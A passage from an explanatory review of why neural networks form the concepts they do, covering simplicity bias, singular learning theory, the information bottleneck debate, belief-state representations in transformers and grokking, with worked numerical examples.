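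Mingard and colleagues then predicted the complexity of the functions that training would find. They multiplied the probability that random weights give a function of complexity K, which depends only on the network, by the probability that a function fits *m* random training examples, which depends only on the data. The second probability is (1 − ε)^m, where ε is the fraction of inputs that the function gets wrong. For example, a function that is wrong on 10 per cent of inputs has a 0.9⁶⁴ chance, about 0.1 per cent, of fitting 64 examples. The product matched the main trends in the trained networks for different targets and amounts of data, although the calculation leaves out gradient descent.

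With MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, larger initial weights and more layers again led to more complex functions before training and worse generalisation after it. The agreement is only qualitative because the data factor is too hard to calculate for images. Mingard and colleagues also expect training to add biases of its own. They think gradient descent probably enables networks to learn features, which the bias at initialisation doesn't explain.

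### When a short formula is hard to find

Lempel–Ziv complexity reveals little about what makes a function simple. In the thesis network, every setting corresponds to a logical formula, a list of conditions joined by "or". Mingard therefore measures a function's complexity by the number of times inputs appear in the shortest such formula for the function or its opposite. Copying *a* has length 1, "*a* and *b*" has length 2, and XOR has length 4. Parity extends XOR to *k* inputs and is true when an odd number of them are true. Its length is *k* × 2^(*k*−1), which is 32 for four inputs and 448 for seven.

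Mingard drew 100 million random parameter settings for a network with four inputs. Functions with short formulas were generally far more common than those with long ones, but parities were rarer than other functions with equally short formulas. The count for XOR suggests that parities are rarer because the parameters can vary little without changing the function. Each condition in a parity's formula picks out a single combination of the relevant inputs, and no condition can cover another's combination.

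The rarity of parity also affected training. The weights in this network can take only a few values, so Mingard trained it by a random search that keeps most changes that lower the error. With seven inputs, the networks eventually learned the parity of up to four of them. For the parity of six or seven, they never did better than chance, and more data made the results for seven worse. Changing any one input reverses the parity of all seven, so known answers for similar inputs are misleading. A penalty on the weights, which in this network penalises long formulas, helped only with parities of up to four inputs.

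The thesis network is less realistic, but it makes it easier to see what "simple" means. It is still a useful warning about the bound, because a function that looks simple to us may be produced by only a small share of the weight settings.

### The bias depends on the architecture

Several design decisions, including the choice between ReLU and tanh, change which functions are common. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) gave random weights to networks of many designs and evaluated them on a grid of inputs. They measured how rapidly the output varied across the grid, how high an order of polynomial was needed to describe it, and how well it compressed. The three measures agreed closely.

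Teney and colleagues found that ReLU networks produced smooth, simple functions whatever their depth and however large their weights. With tanh, sine or Gaussian units, complexity rose sharply with both depth and weight size. Two standard components of modern networks lowered complexity, namely layer normalisation (which rescales the activity in a layer to a fixed mean and spread) and residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output). Multiplying internal signals together, as attention does, raised complexity. The number of units in a layer made no difference. The team also built a network with no preference for low frequencies. With random weights, it produced functions that looked like white noise, and although gradient descent could train it, it was practically useless.

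A bias towards simple functions is therefore not a general property of neural networks. Teney and colleagues suggest that ReLUs, residual connections and layer normalisation became popular partly because they give networks this bias, which suits most real data. If so, learned representations are simple partly because researchers kept using components that favour simple functions.

The same bias makes networks generalise worse when the target is complex. In one task, networks had to add several whole numbers and report whether the sum fell in the lower half of a repeating cycle. ReLU networks learned the rule for a cycle of ten. For cycles of seven and four, where the answer changes more often as the sum increases, they fitted the training data perfectly but failed on new examples. Some networks with other activation functions learned all three versions once Teney and colleagues multiplied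 the input to each activation function by a suitable constant, which had to be larger for shorter cycles.

Another experiment tested which of two features a network would use when either was enough. Each image showed a handwritten digit beside a coloured band, and in the training data both the digit and the strength of the colour predicted the label. Networks with a bias towards low complexity relied on the colour. Reliance on the digit was greatest at an intermediate level of complexity and fell again at higher levels. A simplicity bias can therefore make a network neglect a complex feature that predicts the training labels just as well. Citing *The pitfalls of simplicity bias in neural networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020), Mingard and colleagues also warn that too strong a bias makes complex functions hard to find.

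*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that we should distrust simple solutions to problems that engineers have failed to solve for decades. If a very small network seems to solve such a problem, it probably relies on a superficial feature that will fail on other data. The paper therefore uses small networks to detect shortcuts in a dataset.

Transformers contain some components that favour simpler functions and others that favour more complex ones. Teney and colleagues gave GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, random weights and had it generate 100 tokens from a single random token. Over 1,000 trials, the sequences were relatively simple and repetitive. Changing the activation function altered their complexity much as it had in the smaller networks. This shows that the bias exists in transformers before training, but not how much of it survives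 training on text, where the data and the optimiser also have an influence.

### How precisely the weights must be set

P(f) adds up all the weight settings that give a function, wherever they lie. Training ends at one of them, and what surrounds it also matters. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, describes this neighbourhood. For *n* training examples, it approximates the free energy of a solution as

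F = nL + λ log n

L is the average loss per example, and λ is the learning coefficient. The theory applies to Bayesian learning, which assigns a probability to every setting of the weights according to how well it fits the data. The total probability of the region around a solution is roughly proportional to e^(−F), so the solution with the lowest free energy F dominates.

The learning coefficient, λ, describes how fast the region of good weights shrinks as we demand a lower loss. If we tolerate an excess loss of up to ε, the volume of the region is roughly proportional to ε^λ. Suppose a model has two weights and an excess loss of w₁² + w₂². The good weights fill a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. If only w₁ matters and the excess loss is w₁², they fill a strip of width 2√ε, so λ is 1/2. In an ordinary statistical model, every weight matters in this way and adds 1/2 to λ. A neural network has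 a lower λ than its number of weights would suggest because many of them can change, alone or in combination, without changing its output. Doubling λ gives an effective number of weights, in which a weight that needs only rough tuning counts as less than one.

If two solutions have the same loss after n examples, one with a λ of 1/2 is √n times as probable as one with a λ of 1, apart from constant factors. With 10,000 examples, that is a factor of 100. The result can change if the solution with the higher λ has a loss that is lower by 0.001 per example. With 1,000 examples, the better fit lowers its free energy by 1, but the higher λ raises it by ½ ln 1,000, or about 3.5, so the solution with the lower λ is still about 12 times as probable. With 10,000 examples, the better fit lowers its free energy by 10 and the higher λ raises it by only 4.6, so the solution with the higher λ is about 220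 times as probable.

This is the same kind of trade-off between fit and complexity as in a two-part code. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) proved that if the examples are independent and the model can reproduce their true distribution, some two-part code is about λ log n longer than the ideal code length. This is because *n* examples cannot distinguish values of a weight that differ by much less than 1/√n. With 10,000 examples, we need to state a weight between 0 and 1 only to the nearest hundredth or so. This takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, which is ½ log₂ n. A solution with a λ of 1/4 would need only 3.3 bits in total.

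Urdshals and colleagues tested the connection on Pythia, a family of language models with saved copies from many stages of training. They rounded the weights to fewer and fewer evenly spaced values until the loss had risen by 0.5. They also estimated λ by making small random changes to the trained weights and measuring the average rise in loss. Models with a higher estimated λ tolerated less rounding. For models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, the relation was linear over a large part of training, with an R² of about 0.98.

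The estimated λ rose during training, so these models became harder to compress as they learned. This is compatible with the formula, which allows more complexity as data accumulate, but it rules out the idea that training simply compresses a model into fewer bits. The estimates are uncertain because they depend on the settings of the sampling procedure, and nobody knows the true λ of a large transformer. The match between λ and rounding supports interpreting λ as a description length, but it does not show that gradient descent selects solutions for their low λ.

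Unlike K(f) and P(f), λ can differ between two ways of computing the same function. Consider a model that outputs w₁w₂²x when the correct output is always zero. The settings (w₁, w₂) = (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give the correct output for every x. If x² averages 1, the excess loss is w₁²w₂⁴. With a tolerance of 0.0001, w₂ can vary by about 0.1 in either direction around (1, 0), where λ is 1/4, while w₁ can vary by only about 0.01 around (0, 1), where λ is 1/2.

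This helps explain concepts because it gives us a way to prefer one internal organisation over another even when their outputs are the same. But λ is a single number for a whole solution, so we cannot use it to identify which distinctions the network draws, and solutions with different concepts may have the same λ.

### Strong patterns first

The course of training shows more directly which distinctions form. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) works out this course exactly for a two-layer linear network, to explain why children usually learn broad categories before narrow ones. The network receives an item, such as a canary, and has to output its properties. This table slightly extends the paper's example.

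| Property | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, splits such a table into modes. Each mode links a pattern across the items to the properties that vary with it. For example, one mode has positive values for the canary and the salmon and negative values for the plants, and links this contrast to whether an item moves and whether it has roots. Each mode has a strength *s*, which measures how much of the table it accounts for.

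If the weights start small and the inputs are uncorrelated, the network learns each mode separately. Its progress on a mode, *a*, grows from a small starting value a₀ towards *s*:

a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

The constant τ depends on the learning rate. Progress is slow at first, then fast, then slow again, because the update to each layer is proportional to the weights in the other. While both layers have small weights, neither can change quickly. Strong modes escape from this slow phase sooner. The time a mode needs to come within a₀ of its final strength is about (τ/s) ln(s/a₀). These are the values for the table above, with a₀ = 0.001 and times in units of τ:

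| Mode | Strength | Time to learn | Progress at time 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What all four items share | √7 ≈ 2.65 | 3.0 | over 99% |
| Animals against plants | √3 ≈ 1.73 | 4.3 | 77% |
| Canary against salmon | 1 | 6.9 | 13% |
| Oak against rose | 1 | 6.9 | 13% |

The network therefore separates animals from plants well before it separates the canary from the salmon, and in between it makes systematic mistakes. When it has learned only what all four items share, its output for "swims" is 0.25 for every item, the average over the table. Once it has also learned to separate animals from plants, the output for the canary rises to 0.5, because half of the animals swim. The output falls to 0 only when the network distinguishes the two animals. Saxe and colleagues compare such temporary mistakes to the false beliefs that children hold for a while.

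A network with a single layer of weights computes the same functions but learns all modes at the same relative speed. At time 2.5, each would be about 92 per cent complete. The stages therefore come from both the data and the interaction between layers. In earlier simulations, a nonlinear network showed the same order. It separated animals from plants first, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual items.

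This order depends on how many properties vary together and over how many items. It resembles a preference for simple distinctions, but the formula contains no measure of complexity. Suppose the canary and the salmon each had five properties of their own instead of one. The contrast between them would then have a strength of √5, or about 2.24, and the main contrast between animals and plants would have a strength of about 2.04, so the network would learn the narrower distinction first. Broad categories usually come first because they usually account for more of the data.

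### Prominence does not measure use

A strong mode is also more prominent in the finished network, because the hidden activity along it is proportional to √s. The most prominent distinctions inside a network may therefore be those that contribute most to its output. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) tested this in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* by training networks to report several features that were equally important to the task.

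In their simplest experiment, the researchers trained a network with 32 true-or-false inputs to produce two outputs, a copy of one input and the parity of four others. The remaining inputs were noise. By the end of training, the network got both outputs right on new examples. They then measured how much of the variation in the last hidden layer each feature accounted for. The easy feature, the copied input, accounted for far more than the parity. Its share kept growing long after the network had mastered it, most quickly while the network was learning the parity.

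This imbalance does not necessarily affect the output. Suppose the easy feature moves the activity by 3 in either direction along one axis, and the hard feature moves it by 1 along another. The easy feature accounts for 90 per cent of the variance. But if the next layer multiplies the easy feature by 1/3 and the hard one by 1, both have equally large effects.

The easy feature may dominate because the network learned it first. Lampinen and colleagues tested this by training some networks on the hard feature before adding the easy one. The gap shrank, but the easy feature still dominated. Another possible cause is that a network can compute parity in several ways, as the two formulas for XOR show, so it might represent the parts of the calculation more strongly than the answer. When they counted everything in the activity that depended on the four relevant inputs, the gap remained large for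 networks that had learned both features together but disappeared for networks that had learned the hard feature first. Learning order and the greater variety of ways to compute a hard feature therefore both contribute to the gap.

A feature's frequency also affects how much of a network's activity it accounts for. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on two easy and two hard features. One feature of each kind appeared in half of the examples and the other in a tenth. The rarer feature accounted for less of the activity than the common feature of the same difficulty. In transformers that output features one after another, earlier features tended to account for more of the activity. The researchers found similar patterns in image and language tasks, although some combinations of architecture, optimiser and task weakened or reversed the effect.

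These differences can mislead anyone who examines a network through its main directions of variation. When Lampinen and colleagues plotted the last hidden layer along its two leading directions, the examples formed two clean clusters that reflected only the easy feature. The parity was almost invisible in the plot, although the network computed it perfectly. Measuring how much an output depends on a feature takes an intervention, as Freiesleben's second condition requires.

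## Discarding information the task does not need

In the simplest experiment of Lampinen and colleagues, the network's two outputs depended on only five of its 32 true-or-false inputs. If every input is an independent coin toss, the input carries 32 bits and the two correct outputs carry only 2. The network could discard the other 30 bits without making a mistake. According to the information bottleneck theory of deep learning, training makes networks discard such bits, and concepts are the distinctions that remain. Unlike description length, the number of bits discarded depends on the internal representation itself.

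### The coarsest summary that keeps the answer

A summary T of an input X is a sufficient statistic for a target Y if it contains as much information about Y as X does, that is, if I(T;Y) = I(X;Y). It is minimal if we can calculate it from every other sufficient statistic, which means it keeps only the distinctions needed to predict Y.

Suppose X is a whole number from 0 to 7, with each number equally likely. It carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If the task is to tell odd numbers from even ones, the minimal sufficient statistic sorts the numbers into two groups, {0, 2, 4, 6} and {1, 3, 5, 7}. This statistic carries 1 bit, so a network can discard the other 2 bits. If the task also asks whether the number is at least 4, the statistic needs four groups: {0, 2}, {1, 3}, {4, 6} and {5, 7}. It then carries 2 bits, and the network can discard only 1.

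When the target is uncertain, two inputs belong in the same group exactly when they give every possible target the same probability. This tells us which concepts to expect only once we have chosen a task. For example, numbers are grouped by parity if the task is to tell odd from even, but another task may group them differently.

Sufficiency also doesn't require a network to discard anything, because the number itself is a sufficient statistic for its parity. To predict that the network will keep only the parity, we have to add a penalty for keeping extra bits.

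### A price for each bit

The information bottleneck, which Tishby, Pereira and Bialek proposed around 2000, sets such a price. The best representation Z is the one that minimises

I(X;Z) − β I(Y;Z)

The first term is the information Z carries about the input, and I(Y;Z) is the information it carries about the target. β sets how many bits about the input we will keep to gain one bit about the target. In the parity task, keeping nothing scores 0, keeping the parity scores 1 − β, and keeping the whole number scores 3 − β. Lower scores are better, so it is best to keep nothing when β is below 1 and the parity when β is above 1. Keeping the whole number is never best because it always scores 2 more than keeping the parity.

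Now suppose that 11 per cent of the labels are wrong at random. The parity still takes 1 bit to keep but provides only about 0.5 bits of information about the label. Keeping it scores 1 − 0.5β, which is better than keeping nothing only if β is above 2. A representation could also hold a copy of the parity that is sometimes wrong, which takes fewer bits to keep but provides less information about the label. As β rises, the best copy becomes more accurate.

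The best representations for all values of β form a curve, which shows the most information a representation can contain about the target for a given amount of information about the input, I(X;Z). Räz reads the bottleneck as a kind of statistical explanation. However, it explains how concepts form only if ordinary training moves representations towards this curve, and the basic training loss has no term for I(X;Z).

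### The dispute over two phases

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, reported that training moves representations this way. They trained small tanh networks on a task with 4,096 possible inputs and estimated how much information each layer's activity carried about the input and the target. Both quantities rose early in training, while the error fell quickly. In a second, slower phase, the information about the input fell. *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory and its Applications* (2021) explains that this was surprising because nothing in the training explicitly rewarded efficient representations. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued that the compression was the reason deep networks generalise well.

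To estimate the information, they divided each unit's range of outputs into 30 bins. Two patterns of activity counted as the same if every unit's output fell into the same bin in both.

*On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2018), by Saxe, Bansal and others, disputed the result. According to *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020), they compared the same network with tanh units and with ReLUs. The tanh version showed a compression phase, but the ReLU version showed one only in its last layer, where the units used a different function that, like tanh, levels off at both ends. They saw the same contrast in a network trained on MNIST digits.

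Growing weights alone can make a tanh network appear to compress its input. Suppose a unit receives an input of 1 or 2. With a weight of 0.5, its outputs are 0.46 and 0.76, which fall into different bins. With a weight of 5, both outputs are above 0.999 and fall into the same bin, so the estimate cannot distinguish the two inputs. In a ReLU unit, the same increase in weight moves the outputs further apart, from 0.5 and 1 to 5 and 10.

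*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) identified a deeper problem. Most networks have no internal noise, so the input completely determines the activity. Tanh gives different outputs for different values, so different inputs almost always produce different activity. For 4,096 equally likely inputs, the mutual information between input and activity, I(X;T), is therefore 12 bits in every layer and at every stage of training. For continuous inputs, it is infinite. Since I(X;T) does not change during training, the rise and fall that earlier researchers had plotted must have come from the binning.

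Goldfeld and colleagues made the quantity meaningful by adding a little random noise to the output of every hidden unit. The information then depends on whether patterns of activity differ enough to be distinguished despite the noise. Small amounts of noise hardly affected performance. On MNIST, networks made about 50 validation errors without noise and 51 with a noise level of 0.1.

Suppose a noisy unit receives four equally likely inputs, three of which belong to the same class. If all four outputs are far apart, the unit's activity carries 2 bits about the input. If training pushes the three outputs together until noise hides their differences, it carries only 0.81 bits, just enough to identify the class. Goldfeld and colleagues found that the information fell in some noisy networks and not in others, but that it always tracked how tightly the inputs clustered. Inputs of the same class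 also clustered in networks without noise, and the binned estimates had measured this clustering.

This finding is consistent with part of the original idea. A network that gives similar activity to inputs with the same label distinguishes between classes, which is much like forming a concept. But the differences within each cluster remain, and a later layer with large enough weights could use them, so whether the network has discarded them depends on how precisely we measure its activity.

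The choice of bins also affects the estimates in practice. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) repeated the experiments with 30, 100 and 256 bins and found that the estimates depended heavily on the number of bins, although the phases remained visible in the layers that could be told apart. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) points out that with a single range of bins for a whole ReLU network, all the values in some layers can fall into the lowest bin. When the researchers fitted the bins to the activity instead, they found compression even in networks whose units do not level off, so tanh is not the only source of compression. However, only compression in the last layer was associated with better generalisation. Goldfeld and colleagues also found evidence that compression may not cause networks to generalise.

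### Compression in language models

These disputes were about small networks. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, applied the theory to large language models, where putting every unit's output into bins would take too much memory. They used a soft-entropy estimator, which works in four steps:

1. Rescale the activity for each token to length one, so that only its direction matters.
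2. Compare this direction with 100 random reference directions, and divide one unit of probability among them, with larger shares for the closer ones.
3. Average these shares over many tokens and calculate the entropy of the result, which measures how widely the activity spreads.
4. Do the same for the activity that belongs to each particular input, and subtract the average of these entropies from the overall one.

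With four reference directions, activity spread evenly over all of them has an entropy of 2 bits. If the activity for any given token is spread evenly over just two, 1 bit of entropy remains once we know the token. The activity and the token then share 2 − 1 = 1 bit of information. Conklin and colleagues divide such figures by their maximum and average them over the layers.

They use "complexity" for the information about the input and "expressivity" for the information about the target. The input is the current token, alone or with up to three tokens before it, and the target is an equally short stretch of the text that follows. They measured both quantities on 10,000 passages from a broad collection of web text.

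The main example is OLMo2 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters and publicly available copies from many stages of training. Complexity and expressivity both rose early in training, until the loss began to flatten. For most of the remaining training, complexity fell while expressivity stayed roughly level, at least when the input was a single token. The pattern was similar on two other datasets and with 50 reference directions instead of 100.

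The 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo2 followed the same course, but the 1-billion version did not. After the first phase, its ratio of expressivity to complexity oscillated and slowly worsened. Conklin and colleagues conclude that models with fewer than 7 billion parameters struggle to compress. But the 1.4-billion version of Pythia went through both phases, while the 6.9-billion version was still expanding late in training. Both had trained on about 300 billion tokens, compared with 4 trillion for the smallest OLMo2 model. Conklin and colleagues suggest that the larger Pythia model needed more training and that the smaller one had less data to compress than the OLMo2 model did. If so, compression depends on a model's size relative to its data, and there may be no fixed threshold.

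They also compared 47 models from six families with their average scores on six benchmarks, which cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following.

| Measure | Correlation with average score |
|---|---|
| Complexity | −0.38 |
| Expressivity | 0.08 |
| Expressivity divided by complexity | 0.52 |
| Preference information | 0.76 |

Preference information measures how much a model's activity reveals about whether raters preferred a reply to another reply to the same prompt. The highest correlation in the table therefore concerns something that the better models retain, and is weak evidence of how much they discard. Conklin and colleagues note that the preferred replies were often more relevant or more correct. A model that can tell good answers from bad ones should do well on benchmarks, whether or not it compresses.

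The ratio of expressivity to complexity is closer to the bottleneck theory. Conklin and colleagues call this ratio "optimality" and treat 1, the line where expressivity equals complexity, as the limit. They acknowledge that this limit is generally looser than the true bottleneck curve, which they could not compute for large vocabularies. In the parity task with wrong labels, a representation that holds only the parity has a complexity of 1 bit and an expressivity of 0.5 bits, so its ratio is 0.5 even though it contains nothing irrelevant to the label. Text is also only partly predictable, so a model's distance from the line does not measure how much of its information is superfluous.

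The short contexts cause further problems. If a detail of the current token becomes useful only ten tokens later, keeping it adds to the measured complexity but not to the expressivity, so useful information looks like waste. The straight line also assumes that the activity is related to the target only through the measured input, which is false when that input is a few tokens and the activity depends on up to 512. With inputs of three or four tokens, expressivity fell along with complexity, so by this measure the models also lost relevant information. Conklin and colleagues suggest that the text before and after a given point is too similar for a model to compress one without the other.

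Conklin and colleagues did not test whether changing how strongly a model compresses changes its performance. Their correlations adjust for the number of parameters, but better data or longer training could still improve both compression and benchmark scores. They propose using the ratio to decide when to stop training, which would be a more direct test.

These results partly answer the earlier objections. The estimator ignores the overall size of the activity, and the two phases appear with different numbers of reference directions, so the phases are unlikely to be an accident of one set of bins. But a language model normally processes a text without internal noise, and the argument of Goldfeld and colleagues probably applies to it as well. Two different contexts will almost always produce at least slightly different activity, so the measured fall during training is a fall in how widely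 the activity spreads at a chosen resolution. Conklin and colleagues offer their figures as a way to compare models and do not claim to measure the true entropy. Their evidence makes it more plausible that large models group similar contexts as they train, but it does not show that a pressure to forget causes the grouping.

### Why the next token is not enough

A good next-token predictor may need to keep more information than the probabilities for the next token, even though those probabilities seem to be the minimal sufficient statistic for the task. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) explains why. One of its examples is a process that repeats a three-digit cycle of 0, then 1, then a random digit. The process is a simple hidden Markov model, which produces tokens as it moves between states that an observer cannot see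 directly. Here the hidden state is the position in the cycle.

An observer who knows the rule but not the position first gives each position a probability of 1/3. After each digit, the observer multiplies each position's probability by the chance that the position would have produced that digit, moves each result to the next position in the cycle, and rescales the results to add up to 1. These probabilities are called a belief state. The term describes what an ideal observer would conclude and does not imply that a network holds beliefs.

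| Digits so far | Belief that the next digit is the fixed 0 | the fixed 1 | the random digit | Chance that the next digit is 0 | If it is 0, chance of another 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |

All three rows give the same prediction for the next digit, so a summary that is minimal for that digit would merge them. But the predictions can differ one digit later. After 0, 1, 0 the next digit must be 0, and after 1, 0, 0 it must be 1. A predictor that had merged the two histories could not tell these cases apart, so the minimal sufficient statistic for the entire future has to keep the histories separate.

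This argument is strongest for a recurrent network, which reads one token at a time and carries forward only its current state, so it cannot recover information it has dropped. A transformer can look back at earlier tokens and could in principle work out the position again. Shai and colleagues therefore treat the claim that transformers represent belief states as a hypothesis, although *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) later describes their result as showing that transformers with minimal loss must represent them.

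To test the hypothesis, Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on data from hidden Markov models and looked for a linear map from the transformers' activity to the correct belief states. One process had three hidden states, so each belief state is a point in a triangle, and the possible points form a fractal. A two-dimensional projection of the transformer's 64-dimensional activity closely reproduced this fractal. When the researchers shuffled the belief states among the inputs and fitted the map again, it sent every input to the centre of the triangle, so the fractal did not come from the fitting procedure.

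A second process produces two random bits followed by their XOR. It has 36 belief states, and many of them give the same probabilities for the next token. Shai and colleagues measured the distances between these states in the mapped activity. These distances matched those between the true belief states with an R² of 0.95, but matched those between next-token predictions with an R² of only 0.31. Since they had fitted the map to belief states, this shows that the activity contains information beyond the next-token predictions, but not that this information dominates it. The information appeared in full only when they combined all the layers. Someone else built a transformer by hand that solves this task perfectly without a linear representation of belief states, so good prediction does not require one.

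These transformers had trained on the processes being studied, which had at most five hidden states and three tokens. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested six open language models on 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them designed for the study. The language models had to infer each process solely from a prompt of 20,000 letters. Near the end of the prompts, linear probes recovered the belief states with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the language model and the process. In two of the four families of processes, the probes recovered more than a linear function of the next-token probabilities could.

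Balcells and colleagues also changed the model's activity at the last ten positions to match the belief state from a different sequence. The model's output moved towards the prediction that the new belief state implies, and a random belief state did not have this effect. However, every belief state includes a prediction for the next token, so this experiment alone cannot show that the rest of the belief state matters. In a further test, the researchers altered the belief state without changing its next-token prediction. They could still read the alteration from later layers, but whether it affects predictions further ahead remains open.

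The models were also far from ideal observers. In each family of processes, the median accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B, the model studied most closely, matched that of a predictor that uses only the last three to five letters. Balcells and colleagues chose processes that suited the test, and they caution that the models might represent some other feature from which a probe can calculate the belief state.

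*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) uses text closer to ordinary language. The researchers used a language model to generate text while a hidden variable moved around a ring of eight states, then trained a second model on that text. They could read a noisier version of the ideal observer's belief state from the second model's activity. Much of this came from recognising the current state. The R² was only about 0.08 higher than for a control model trained on the same eight states without the ring, a difference the researchers attribute to the second model having learned how one state leads to the next.

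These experiments support a modified version of the bottleneck idea, in which the target to predict is everything that may follow. That would explain why a model keeps distinctions that make no difference to its next output. The experiments are weaker evidence that a model discards information irrelevant to that target, because a probe can find a belief state whether or not the model also keeps such information. Shai and colleagues point out that the full belief state for natural language would need more dimensions than a layer has, so a model could hold only a compressed version.

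### Whose categories are efficient

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared how much detail people and language models give up when they sort things into categories. They used classic psychological experiments on 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture and birds. For each of more than 40 models, they sorted the words' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent them, into as many clusters as there were human categories.

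The clusters resembled the human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged about 0.55 in their best layers. The match within categories was much weaker. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, for example. In most models, the similarity between an item's embedding and its category's embedding correlated below 0.2 with human ratings of typicality.

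In OLMo-7B, an earlier OLMo model, agreement between the model's categories and the human ones reached 80 per cent of its final level in the first tenth of training. It then improved slowly, while the layer with the best agreement moved from the 29th to the 23rd. Shani and colleagues interpret this as a reorganisation towards more efficient representations.

To compare efficiency, they score a set of categories C by

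L = I(X;C) + β × D

I(X;C) is the information an item's category gives about which item it is. For eight items, it is 3 − 2 = 1 bit if they are in two groups of four and 2 bits if they are in four pairs. D is the average squared distance between an item's embedding and the mean of its group. Broad categories have a lower I(X;C) but usually a larger D, and a low L means that the two quantities together are small. With β set to 1, the models' clusters had a lower L than the human categories at every number of clusters tested. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models compress more aggressively than people, who keep details that help them reason flexibly.

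The method makes this result hard to avoid. Shani and colleagues found the clusters with k-means, which tries to minimize D, the average squared distance between items and the mean of their group. The embeddings also come from the models, so the study compares groups chosen to be compact in a model's own space with groups that people formed for other reasons. The balance between the two terms is also arbitrary, because doubling every number in the embeddings would quadruple D and leave the bits unchanged. The result shows that human categories are not the most compact groups in the models' embeddings, but it doesn't show how much detail people or models discard.

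Shani and colleagues found no correlation between L and scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, whereas Conklin and colleagues found that their ratio predicted benchmark performance. The results are compatible because L concerns clusters of single words, while the ratio concerns activity over running text.

Studies of colour words support nearly the opposite conclusion about human categories. They model a speaker who has a colour in mind and chooses a word for it. *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (2023) describes the speaker's mental representation as a set of probabilities centred on that colour in a standard perceptual colour space, which allows for some imprecision. The complexity of a vocabulary is the amount of information a word carries about this representation, and its accuracy reflects how well a listener can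 recover the colour. A language that uses the same word for every colour has a complexity of 0 bits, but the listener learns nothing about which colour the speaker has in mind. A language with two equally common words and a sharp boundary between them has a complexity of 1 bit.

*Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018) reports that colour vocabularies across languages come close to the best possible trade-off between complexity and accuracy. A single parameter, β, accounted for much of the difference between languages. As β rises, the optimal vocabulary changes in sudden steps, which may resemble the way real vocabularies develop. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) reports near-optimal trade-offs for the names of household containers too.

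Human categories can be efficient in these studies but inefficient in Shani and colleagues' study because the studies measure the loss of detail differently. Zaslavsky and colleagues judged colour words by how well they convey what people perceive, while Shani and colleagues judged categories by distances between word embeddings. A category such as "bird" also helps people infer that an unfamiliar animal lays eggs, but neither study measured this benefit. In the bottleneck framework, each of these purposes is a different target Y, and a grouping that keeps unnecessary bits for one target may be minimal for another. A more even comparison would also score the models' clusters by distances taken from human similarity judgements, and the models might then be less efficient than people.

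## The cost of a solution in weights

Ordinary training sets no price on the bits that a representation keeps, but many training runs do charge for large weights. With weight decay, gradient descent minimises

L + (α/2) × Σ w²

where L is the loss on the training data, the sum runs over all the weights *w*, and α sets the strength of the penalty. If two solutions have the same L, the one with the smaller sum of squares has the lower total. The penalty can therefore decide between solutions that fit the data equally well.

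Suppose a network must produce an output of 6 from a strong internal signal of size 3, a weak one of size 1, or both, and the penalty is the sum of its squared weights. Using only the strong signal takes a weight of 2, for a penalty of 4. Using only the weak signal takes a weight of 6, for a penalty of 36. The lowest penalty is 3.6, which comes from using both, with a weight of 1.8 on the strong signal and 0.6 on the weak one. If each signal instead passes through two weights in a row, the lowest penalty for using a signal is proportional to how much it contributes to the output. Producing the full 6 then carries a penalty of 4 with the strong signal alone and 12 with the weak one alone. Any blend has a penalty above 4, so using only the strong signal is now best.

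### Addition on a circle

The best-known test case is grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but generalises only much later. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied it in a small transformer that learned addition modulo 113. Numbers wrap around to 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all of these right but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100 per cent.

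The network receives each number as an arbitrary token, with nothing to indicate that 5 comes between 4 and 6. Nanda and colleagues found that it nevertheless learns to place the numbers around a circle and to add them by rotation:

1. The first weights turn the number *a* into cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), the coordinates of a point on a circle at the angle *wa*. They do the same for *b*. The angle *w* is 2π*k*/113, where the whole number *k* is the frequency.
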